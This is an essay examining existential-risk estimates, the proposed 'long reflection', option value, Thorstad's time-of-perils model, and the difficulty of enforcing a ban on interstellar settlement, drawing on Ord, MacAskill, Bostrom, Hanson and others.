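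Writing down an estimate doesn't make it reliable, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government owes the public reasons for costly restrictions, which a survey median doesn't provide. But a decision often requires much less precision than a forecast. The tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, and its AI experts, at 3%, would both find this safeguard worth its cost. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 1% and they would disagree. If Ord's 10% were 50,000 times too high, the risk would be 1 in 500,000, and the safeguard would be a waste of money at either price.

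## The long reflection and the argument for waiting

The long reflection would be a period of moral inquiry that begins only after humanity has reached existential security, so the case for it doesn't depend on whether existential risk this century is 1 in 6 or far lower. Its advocates have suggested lengths from centuries to a million years.

### Versions of the proposal

MacAskill described the idea in two interviews in 2018. In January he told Wiblin and Harris (2018, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*) that perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what matters, with far better technology and knowledge than anyone has now. In September, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he extended the period to perhaps a million years. Michael Aird's *Quotes about the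 long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects these and other early statements, including Ord's and one from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford.

| Version | Suggested length |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020 | Centuries or more |
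| MacAskill, *What We Owe the Future*, 2022 | Many centuries |

MacAskill justified his figures by the length of humanity's future and didn't try to estimate how fast moral understanding improves. He compared humanity to a person choosing a career, who ought to think for at least a few minutes first. Wiblin suggested spending 0.1% of humanity's future on reflection. If that future lasts a billion years, 0.1% is a million years, and 10,000 years corresponds to about seven hours of an 80-year life. The comparison shows that even a long wait would take up little of humanity's future, but it doesn't show that a long wait is necessary.

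In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill relies less on debate alone and wants many different cultures to coexist, with fairly free migration between them, because people's choices about where to live give some evidence of which societies are better.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, notes that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan, and that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years. It suggests that advanced AI might do more of the thinking in a few years than humans could in a thousand. That may be true of the amount of thinking, but nobody can check a moral argument the way a mathematician can check a machine's proof.

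### What would wait and what would go on

In passages that MichaelA quotes from *The Precipice*, Ord writes that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold" during the long reflection. People would still do science, cure diseases, trade and make art. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, which lasted for centuries and involved many fields.

Advocates of a long reflection would postpone actions that could permanently determine large parts of the future, mainly settling other star systems, creating a political order that nobody could later remove, and making lasting changes to human nature. MacAskill would also postpone handing moral decisions to machines. He told the Future of Life Institute that it would be reckless to ask obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find.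 He would have the systems offer arguments while people made the judgements, and he would make any transfer of control gradual.

Ord thinks humanity needs enough confidence in the general direction before each large step, rather than a complete moral theory, so it could take some steps much earlier than others. His guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, with an exception for options that would themselves close off many others, such as deliberate extinction. He would make those very hard to choose, perhaps by requiring a large supermajority, but not impossible.

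Changes to human nature are the hardest case. MacAskill thinks greater intelligence and empathy would be good on almost any moral view, other things being equal, and the Global Priorities Institute also mentions that improved cognitive ability could help reflection. But a change that makes people think better could also change what they care about. Some of the changes that would most help the long reflection might therefore be ones it is supposed to postpone.

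### The argument from moral error

The case for waiting has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Past generations were confident in moral views that were gravely wrong.
2. People today probably hold some views of this kind too.
3. Some of the choices ahead are vast and permanent.
4. Waiting costs little compared with getting one of those choices wrong.
5. So humanity should wait and reflect before making them.

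Some of the most careful thinkers in history made moral errors. MacAskill cites Aristotle, who worked hard to find out how people should live and still defended slavery. Wiblin and Harris add Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth.

One commenter on MichaelA's post argued that Aristotle's view of slavery was a practical judgement about an economy without machines, and that he would have changed his mind if he had seen a modern production line. Aristotle's writing partly supports this, since he said that masters would not need slaves if looms could weave by themselves. But he also believed that some people were slaves by nature, and better machines would not have corrected that belief. The distinction matters because better technology can remove the excuse for a practice without anyone doing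 any philosophy.

A sceptic could accept the historical record and still think that few serious moral errors remain, since later generations corrected so many. Ord (2020) agrees in *The Long Reflection*, an extract from his book, that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries. His main evidence that grave errors remain is the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry, which people began to take seriously only after industrial farming had made it much worse. *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* (Ord, 2020) adds that most people didn't consider environmental damage a moral matter at all until the 1960s. Ord also asks whether people today are living in the middle of a moral catastrophe, as citizens of slaveholding societies were.

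Relativists reject the idea of moral error because they think morality is only what a society wants. MacAskill replies that a few hundred years ago, asking what society wanted would have meant asking what white men wanted. *For A Deep Reflection* adds that the argument doesn't need objective moral truth. Someone who wanted to make the universe beautiful would have reason to think carefully first, even if beauty is subjective.

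A more difficult objection is that every generation judges the past by its own standards. If moral views merely drifted, people would still look back on their ancestors as mistaken. Today's views would then be no better founded than the ones they replaced, and the reason to expect reflection to improve them would be gone.

### Why the choices might be permanent

*For A Deep Reflection* considers what might have happened if people had begun settling the galaxy earlier. A few hundred years ago they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago segregation. If they began today, they might take factory farming.

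Disagreements among philosophers could matter just as much. On the total view of population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding it up, so a person below the threshold lowers the total. If a trillion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, the population is worth plus one trillion on the total view and minus one trillion on the critical-level view. Filling the galaxies with such people would therefore be very good or very bad, depending on which view is right.

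The most distant settlements would be impossible to recall. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that anything travelling at the speed of light could eventually reach places now up to 16.5 billion light years away. A ship that went more than half that distance could never return, or even send a signal home, because the space in between would expand too fast. Settlements around nearby stars would stay in contact, so people could in principle still persuade them to change course. Settlement would therefore become irreversible in stages, which fits Ord's advice to demand more confidence before larger steps.

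The EA Forum's *Long reflection* credits Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson with an objection to the order of events. Humanity could probably reach existential security only by making large, irreversible decisions about world government, human enhancement and perhaps space settlement, which the long reflection is meant to postpone. Ord partly accepts this. He says that protecting humanity's future means locking in a few constraints to avoid worse kinds of lock-in. The objection shows that the stages can't be as separate as his strategy suggests, but it is a weaker argument against postponing decisions that safety doesn't require.

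### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards irreversible projects if it ignores what people could learn by waiting.

Suppose a company could flood a valley for a dam (all the values are invented). It would gain $10 million if the valley is ordinary and lose $8 million if the valley turns out to be valuable, for example because a rare medicinal plant grows there. Each is equally likely. The expected gain from building now is

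0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $1 million

That looks better than leaving the valley alone. But suppose a survey would settle the question within a year, and the delay would cut the possible gain to $9 million. The company would then build only if the valley was ordinary:

0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = $4.5 million

Keeping the choice open is therefore worth $3.5 million, all of which comes from the survey. If the company waited a year, learned nothing and built the dam anyway, its expected gain would drop to $0.5 million.

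MacAskill applies the same reasoning to ethics and calls the result "moral option value". Here people hope to learn which outcomes are good, and nobody can promise that a survey will tell them.

Suppose that if humanity acts now, it has a 60% chance of making the right choice about its future, and that reflection would raise this to 80%. Score the right choice as 1 and the wrong one as 0, and let r be the share of the value that survives the wait. Waiting is better if

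0.8 × r > 0.6

so r has to be more than 75%. If reflection raised the chance only to 61%, more than 98% would have to survive.

The threshold also depends on how bad the wrong choice is:

| Value of the wrong choice | Acting now | Acting after reflection, before losses | Share that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as good as the right one | 0.8 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 75% |
| As bad as the right one is good | 0.2 | 0.6 | 33% |

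People who think most futures would be fairly good therefore have less reason to wait than people who worry that a mistake could be as bad as the population example above.

The share that survives has two parts:

r = s × (1 − d)

Here s is the chance that humanity can still make the choice after waiting, and d is the share of the universe's resources it loses while waiting.

### The price of delay

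The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies keep moving out of reach. Ord estimates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. The table gives his rounded figures for long delays, as fractions, and figures for two shorter delays calculated from that yearly rate.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 500 years | 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
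| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |
| 150 billion years | Nearly all |

After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. The proportions are about the same for ships travelling at between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. They assume the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the analysis would need redoing if the universe's expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

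Waiting 10,000 years would lose one part in 500,000 of the reachable galaxies. The absolute loss is enormous, since Ord's estimate of three galaxies a year adds up to 30,000. But about 20 billion are within reach, and Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters. In the worked example, reflection would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of the right choice from 60% to just 60.00012%.

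Nick Bostrom had already estimated a different cost, the energy that stars give off while nobody is using it. In Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, he considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he takes to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Each second of delay would then cost over ten trillion potential lives. With simulated minds running on computers, his figure rises to 10²⁹ lives a second. (The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use the phrase for the loss from extinction, which isn't what Bostrom meant by it.)

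Bostrom uses these numbers to argue against haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than one percentage point of the total value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At the same rate, waiting 10,000 years would lose at most about 0.001% of the value. That is five times the loss from receding galaxies, and the two together come to only about 1 part in 80,000.

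Danger during the wait is a much bigger drawback than the loss of galaxies. Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards alone at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year, which is 5,000 times the share of galaxies lost each year. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected on these grounds, and also argued that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody tests them against the world. The reader would prefer humanity to reflect while it expands.

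### Who rejects this accounting

Bostrom's calculation counts every potential life equally, whenever it would be lived. On "person-affecting" views, people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create more people is no loss. Someone who holds such a view has little reason to care about a trillion unborn settlers, but a strong reason to want technology that could prevent people now living from dying of old age. Bostrom accepts that people with this view should put more weight on speed, and balance the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die during the wait.

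About 60 million people die each year, roughly 1 in 130 of those alive. If a year's delay in some technology meant that all of them missed out on a much longer life, the proportional loss would be nearly 40 million times the proportional loss of galaxies. This is an objection to the long reflection only if the reflection would delay that technology. Ord would let medicine continue, but a treatment that let people live for thousands of years might count as a lasting change to human nature.

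Discounting future benefits would also change the result. In the worked example, waiting becomes a mistake if it loses more than 25% of the value, and a discount rate of just 0.003% a year would lose that much over 10,000 years. Many philosophers think it's wrong to care less about people merely because they will live later, but for anyone who does, even at this low rate, a 10,000-year delay would be a large loss.

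Some people prioritize preventing suffering and think empty galaxies are no loss. For them, a delay in settling the galaxies might even be good, since settlers could spread suffering. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, thinks people with such views should not put too much weight on option value. He argues that if careful, compassionate people control the future and are willing to change course, most of the bad outcomes will already have been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before such people take control. He concludes that preventing those cases may be more urgent than making sure humanity survives to reflect.

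## How low risk must fall before humanity can afford to wait

Receding galaxies and wasted starlight cost so little that the case for waiting depends mostly on whether humanity would survive the wait. Suppose the existential risk is r in every century, independent of what happened in earlier ones. The chance of lasting n centuries is then (1 − r)^n, and a 90% chance of lasting that long requires

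r ≤ 1 − 0.9^(1/n)

| Length of the wait | Highest risk per century for 90% survival | Survival at 1 in 6 | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 95 | 16% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 950 | 1 in 83 million | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 95,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 1 in 22,000 | 37% |

The risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 6, would have to fall about 16-fold for the shortest of these waits and about 16,000-fold for the longest. The last column uses his estimate of natural risk. Even if humanity eliminated every risk it creates, it would probably not survive a million-year reflection unless it learned to prevent or withstand supervolcanic eruptions, which account for nearly all of that estimate.

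The smaller risks in Ord's table matter much more here than they did in his total. If the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and both catch-all categories dropped to zero, the remaining risks would still total about 1 in 300 per century, which gives a 73% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

The 90% standard is arbitrary. In the earlier example, where reflection raised the chance of the right choice from 60% to 80%, waiting was the better choice if more than 75% of the value survived. By that standard, the risk during a 10,000-year wait would have to stay below about 1 in 350 per century. Both standards are somewhat too strict because they count all of this risk against waiting, including the part humanity would still face if it settled other star systems immediately.

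### Existential security

In the passages quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord says existential security requires humanity to get out of immediate danger and to set up lasting safeguards so that later dangers never grow as serious. He treats risk as a budget for humanity's entire future, which no generation can refill. At a steady 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only 5% of the time it has already survived.

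If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.46%

This example meets the 90% standard for a wait of any length, but it starts after most of the reduction in risk has already happened. If risk starts at 1 in 6, the same rate of decline gives only a 17% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

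Commenters on *AMA*, a March 2020 thread of forum readers' questions to Ord, pointed out that humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite number. A risk of 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on fails this test, because the sum grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that humanity would still have a 91% chance of lasting a million years, so a long reflection doesn't require risks low enough for humanity to survive forever.

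Ord thinks a continued decline in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. An institution or a piece of research can reduce risk in many later centuries, so a constant level of effort could keep lowering the risk. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. That would stop new risks from appearing, but people would still have to control the old ones.

### Thorstad's model

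The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries, and then stay low. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds inventing the means to destroy themselves, with some learning to limit those means and others perishing. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) builds on a model of Ord's to argue that people who believe risk estimates as high as Ord's need this hypothesis if they also think that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. *High risk, low reward* is a later version of the argument.

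In the simplest form of the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk is always r, and a catastrophe ends all value. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

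f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to cut, but it shortens the future that the cut would save in the same proportion. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and neither is worth more than half a century of human life. Removing one percentage point is worth only a tenth as much at 20% as at 2%.

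Thorstad tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth a modest 4.5v, while cutting a 0.02% risk by a tenth is worth about 5 million v. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every future century is worth only 45v if the risk starts at 20%.

A time of perils changes the result. Let the high risk r last for N centuries and then drop permanently to a lower level, s. The gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

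fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term can't exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be very large. These are Thorstad's results for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
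| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The usual conclusion holds only if the dangerous period is short and risk then falls by a factor of hundreds or thousands. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, followed by a long and happy life. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. But if the danger lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

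### Whether risk will fall that far

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad objects that Ord gives few details of how this would reduce risk so far and so fast. A united humanity would have about six times as many people to protect as China or India does, and twenty times as many as a country with 5% of the world's population. That might make safety twenty times as important to its leaders, but the drop from 20% to 0.01% is 2,000-fold.

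Another argument comes from a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend a growing share on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments. But most of the risk in Ord's table comes from new technology, and people can invent a dangerous technology without consuming much. The result also depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

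Thorstad also argues that settling Mars would help mostly with natural hazards, which contribute little to total risk. An AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils. This is a large omission, because many people who believe the hypothesis rely on that possibility.

Several readers commented on a version that he posted online, and one objected to the assumption that the risk is constant. If humanity survives another 79 centuries, people should conclude that the risk was probably lower than it had seemed, so the expected risk in the 80th is lower too. This makes a large difference over a long wait. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. A constant risk at the average of these, about 10%, would give humanity a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting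 10,000 years. The true chance is about 50%, because humanity would almost certainly survive if the lower figure were right.

The reply does much less to raise the value of reducing risk now. In this example, cutting the current risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whichever figure is right. Multiplying the average gain in survival by the average value of the future gives 50v, which is 500 times too high because it combines the danger of one possible world with the long future of the other. Another commenter warned against this mistake. Reducing risk now has a large value only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

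A different objection is that Thorstad underestimates how much better later centuries could be. Humanity uses such a tiny share of the Sun's energy that a civilisation using all of it might produce a billion times as much value per century. If that growth arrived after ten centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 10 million v, even with a 20% risk forever. Thorstad tested steady growth but not a jump like this. The objection seems sound, but advocates of a long reflection can't easily use it, because if they postponed the growth for 10,000 years at the same risk, it would add only about 0.02v to the value of that cut.

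One commenter thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a very safe state, with cheap detection and sterilisation to stop diseases, settlements in space, and AI systems that could enforce treaties for billions of years. A 50% chance of this would only halve the large values in Thorstad's table. Thorstad granted that even one chance in a million could be enough on many assumptions. But he thinks people need a positive argument for assigning even that probability, since few quantities rise steeply, fall almost to zero and stay there forever. Another reader answered that risk was low for most of human history, so a return to a low level is no stranger than a permanently high one.

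General patterns like these can't settle the question, which depends on particular technologies. But Thorstad is right that risk has to stay low. If one century in every hundred had a 20% risk and the others had none, humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving 10,000 years and practically no chance of surviving a million.

### Whether safety requires the choices that should wait

Even if risk can fall that far, Stocker and Hanson object that safety may itself require irreversible choices. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker gives the example of nuclear war. The danger comes mainly from politics, so removing it might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People would have to create that political order before reflecting on whether it was good.

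Stocker raises the same problem about the wait itself. Some 500 generations would have to give up short-term gains for the sake of distant descendants. Much longer lives might make that bearable, but extending lives that much is another choice that should wait. He also expects some groups to break the agreement in order to reach the galaxy first, and thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them.

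Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control. If the future without that government is worth 1 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is 0.99. The government would therefore do more harm than good if it made the future more than 1% worse. With a risk of 1 in 6, the government would be worth accepting even if it made the future up to a sixth worse. High estimates of existential risk thus make permanent restrictions look more attractive, which is a reason to check such estimates carefully before using them to justify a world government.

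In *AMA*, a reader asked Ord whether the "preventive policing and global governance" that Bostrom has discussed might lead to permanent totalitarianism, or to norms so cautious that they stifled free thought. Choices about advanced AI might also be hard to reverse, so people would need some idea of what to value before making them. Ord planned to answer questions on video, and the thread has no written reply from him. He already concedes part of the point by being willing to lock in a few constraints.

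One defender of the long reflection argued on the forum that humanity would need decent answers to some of these questions just to avoid catastrophe, so any society that reached the long reflection would probably have found them. The argument is plausible for questions that affect survival, such as how to control AI, but less convincing for the design of a world government, because a cruel government might keep people alive as reliably as a good one.

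Humanity could also rely on safeguards that it can undo. A later generation can close a disease-monitoring programme or leave an arms treaty, so neither commits humanity to one future, but neither is certain to last. This trade-off gets harder as the wait gets longer. A society that sometimes neglected its safeguards might still keep the average risk near 1 in 95 per century, which is low enough for a 1,000-year reflection. It is much harder to see how a society could keep the risk at 1 in 95,000 per century for a million years without institutions that nobody could abolish.

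The best reply Stocker considers is that the reflection might be very short. By one estimate he cites, a planet-sized computer could perform in a millionth of a second as many mental operations as all the humans who have ever lived. He answers that humanity could lock in a bad future while it was building the computer. Still, a short reflection could tolerate a much higher risk per century. Even at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving a ten-year reflection, so it wouldn't need to reach existential security first. But it would need to trust the computer, and AI is the largest risk in Ord's table.

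## What postponing irreversible choices would require

Throughout a long reflection, humanity would have to survive and also postpone certain irreversible choices. Even people who thought the reflection was a waste of time would have to comply. A ban on settling other star systems is a good test case, because advocates of a long reflection usually want one and a single group could break it. Somebody would have to define what the ban covered, stop anyone who tried to leave, and decide when to lift it.

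### Which choices would wait

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, begins with the premise that irreversible change is common. People make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are so broad and deep that undoing them would take enormous effort. The worldwide spread of English, for example, was unplanned and would now be too hard to reverse. A society that wanted to prevent all such changes for centuries would have to control far more than space launches and laboratory research.

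Ord thinks this criticism attacks a "straw man". In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, he says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning every new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical choices, such as building superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans) or spreading humanity across the galaxy. People would consider each case separately and go ahead once they had shown that the risk was low, found a safer version, or concluded that they couldn't avoid the risk.

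That still leaves the question of which changes to forbid. One defender on the EA Forum suggested forbidding only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson replied that with enough money and coordination, people could arguably reverse anything except extinction, so the answer depends on how much money and coordination is too much. Another commenter doubted that governments could fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for a thousand years, any treatment that let people live past 120, because too many people would want the treatment for themselves.

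Far fewer people would miss the chance to settle another star, and the case for treating that choice as permanent is unusually strong. MacAskill makes it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first can keep it for good. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on who was rich or powerful when settlement began.

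Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, doubt that first claims matter so much. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. Owners trade, rivals invent substitutes, and governments break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib would therefore assign clear property rights in space, even on a first-come basis, and let markets reallocate them. The analogy is weaker in space because claims there would be harder to regulate. American courts could break up Standard Oil because it was within their reach, but a ruling from Earth would take over four years to reach even the nearest star, and people there might be free to ignore it.

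### Stopping anyone who leaves early

Sending a small craft to another star takes surprisingly little energy. To get 1 kg to a tenth of the speed of light takes

½ × 1 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

which a large power station generates in about five days. A one-tonne craft would need about 0.4% of the electricity that the world now generates in a year. The real cost would be higher, since no engine is perfectly efficient and the craft would have to slow down on arrival. Nobody can build one today. But MacAskill thinks that settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up research, because a small craft could carry an AI system and tiny robots that build everything else when they arrive.

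The authorities might still catch a slow ship. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would take 42 years to reach the nearest star. An interceptor flying twice as fast would take 21, so they would have about 21 years to notice and respond. If the ship flew at 99% of the speed of light and the interceptor at 99.9%, they would have two weeks. Anyone who kept such interceptors ready would also have the technology the ban was meant to keep out of use.

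Most of the enforcement would therefore have to happen before launch. Suppose that m groups could build such a ship and that each has a chance q of getting one away in any year. The chance that the ban holds for T years is

(1 − q)^(mT)

With 100 capable groups, a ban has a 90% chance of lasting ten years only if each group's annual chance of breaking it is below about 1 in 9,500. For the ban to last 10,000 years with the same probability, that chance has to be below about 1 in 9.5 million, which would probably require much more intrusive policing. One escape would give every other group a strong reason to leave too, before the first had taken too much, though it wouldn't necessarily decide the galaxy's future.

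MacAskill is more hopeful about getting governments to cooperate. *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) discusses a race between two countries to develop AI. Each would gain by speeding up while the other held back, though both would rather hold back together than race. If they chose only once, both would race. But spies would soon notice cheating, so the countries choose repeatedly, and each can punish the other for breaking its word.

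How well this works depends on the prize for cheating. Let mutual restraint be worth 3 a year to each country and an open race 1, and let a year of successful cheating be worth C, after which both race forever. Restraint pays if a country values next year's payoff at no less than

(C − 3)/(C − 1)

of this year's. If C is 5, the country has to value next year at least half as much as this one, which most governments do. If C is 100, the figure is 98%. The threat of punishment could therefore work against slow and visible preparations, such as building a huge number of power stations. It works badly against the launch itself, because settlers who have left for good have much less reason to fear what happens next.

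The same essay suggests lighter rules than a full ban. A new treaty could make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Restrictions could also take effect only once the space economy reached 1% the size of Earth's. MacAskill thinks a clause like this might meet little resistance now, while settlement seems so remote that hardly anyone has a stake in it. He mentions an exception for missions that inspectors have verified as scientific. This could be a dangerous loophole, because robots that could build a telescope at another star could probably build a settlement too.

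### A ban that nobody could lift

Hanson's main fear is that the restrictions would work so well that the reflection might never end. Preventing irreversible change everywhere for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. He thinks it would deserve the name "world government". After generations, people would be used to a static world of moral debate, and many would see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so.

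One commenter replied that most of human history was static compared with the last few centuries, so people would probably cope. If anything, this supports Hanson, because comfortable people have little reason to vote for change. The rest of the argument was largely about what makes a future good. Other defenders said that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than a future in which competition wears away everything people care about. Hanson answered that he would prefer an unregulated society of emulated minds, which are copies of human brains running on computers, to an eternal long reflection. He also doubted that rules made after a long reflection would improve such a society.

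Ord's narrower proposal avoids much of the objection, because a world where people can still invent, trade and migrate is hardly static. But the veto is a problem for even the narrowest ban. Suppose there are ten blocs of countries and that, once lifting the ban is the right decision, each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to it. If all ten must agree, the chance of lifting the ban at any one vote is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If seven are enough, it is almost 99%.

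MacAskill's remedy is to have new laws and institutions of this kind expire after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

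With an expiry date, a veto can end the ban instead of keeping it in place. If renewal needed all ten blocs, and each was 90% likely to vote for it when renewal was right, the ban would have only a 35% chance of surviving its first renewal and a 0.5% chance of surviving five. If seven votes were enough, it would have a 94% chance of surviving five. Letting the ban lapse by accident would be worse than keeping it too long, because people can repeal a ban, unless Hanson's fear comes true, but they can't call back ships that have left.

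Machines could enforce a ban far more reliably than officials, which would make Hanson's problem worse. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could give an AI system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. A ban on leaving the solar system might then have almost no defectors, but it might also be impossible to change if it were badly worded.

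Goldstein and Salib think such permanence is less likely than it sounds. They point out that the best-known argument for it assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights are designed to stop one from forming. This is a good reply to the scenario of a single ruler but a weaker one to the scenario of a treaty, which two rival governments could agree to without either dominating the other. Goldstein and Salib also doubt, though, that negotiators would want a treaty that strong.

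### Whether people would reason worse

In 2022, an EA Forum writer who posts as Larks raised a different objection, that people might become worse at finding out what is valuable even if the ban worked perfectly. In the past, bad thinking had consequences. Tribes that deceived themselves too much failed at hunting, countries that misunderstood the world lost wars, and firms that misjudged their customers went bankrupt. Without war, growth or expansion, people would still take up ideas because they were fun to believe, made the believer look good or shamed anyone who disagreed, but fewer people would suffer for being wrong. Larks sees universities as a warning, arguing that political fashions became more entrenched there than in business, where mistakes cost money.

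Stagnation could also corrupt moral debate. In a growing economy, most people can get richer over their lives. When the economy stops growing, one person's gain is another's loss, so people put their effort into politics, where it helps to argue that they deserve more. Larks expects people to choose their conclusions first and then argue for them. Japan shut out most of the world for over two centuries, and Larks knows of no great advance that resulted.

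The argument is weakest where it moves from practical success to moral insight. True beliefs about weapons and customers help people succeed in war and commerce, but true beliefs about cruelty don't reliably do so, and slave traders made money for centuries despite theirs being false. Larks answers that engineering and business train people to follow an argument and change their minds, and that some moral questions depend on facts, such as what happens when people are free to choose how to live. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that competition improves people's moral judgement overall.

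Larks grants that advocates of a long reflection may not mean to stop economic growth. A ban only on settling other star systems would still allow a lot of it. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 300 years to equal the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about 1,000 years to equal the Sun's entire output. So the ban would barely slow material progress for several centuries, and settlements around the Sun could test different ways of living in the meantime. A 10,000-year ban would eventually cause the stagnation Larks describes, unless growth had already slowed for other reasons.

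Economic growth also makes a long reflection harder. Goldstein and Salib note that at 3% annual growth, the economy would be over 360 times as large after 200 years. They argue that people couldn't spend those 200 years preparing for radical change unless they first prevented it. This is a strong objection to a reflection meant to precede all major change, but a much weaker one to postponing a few particular choices while other changes continue.

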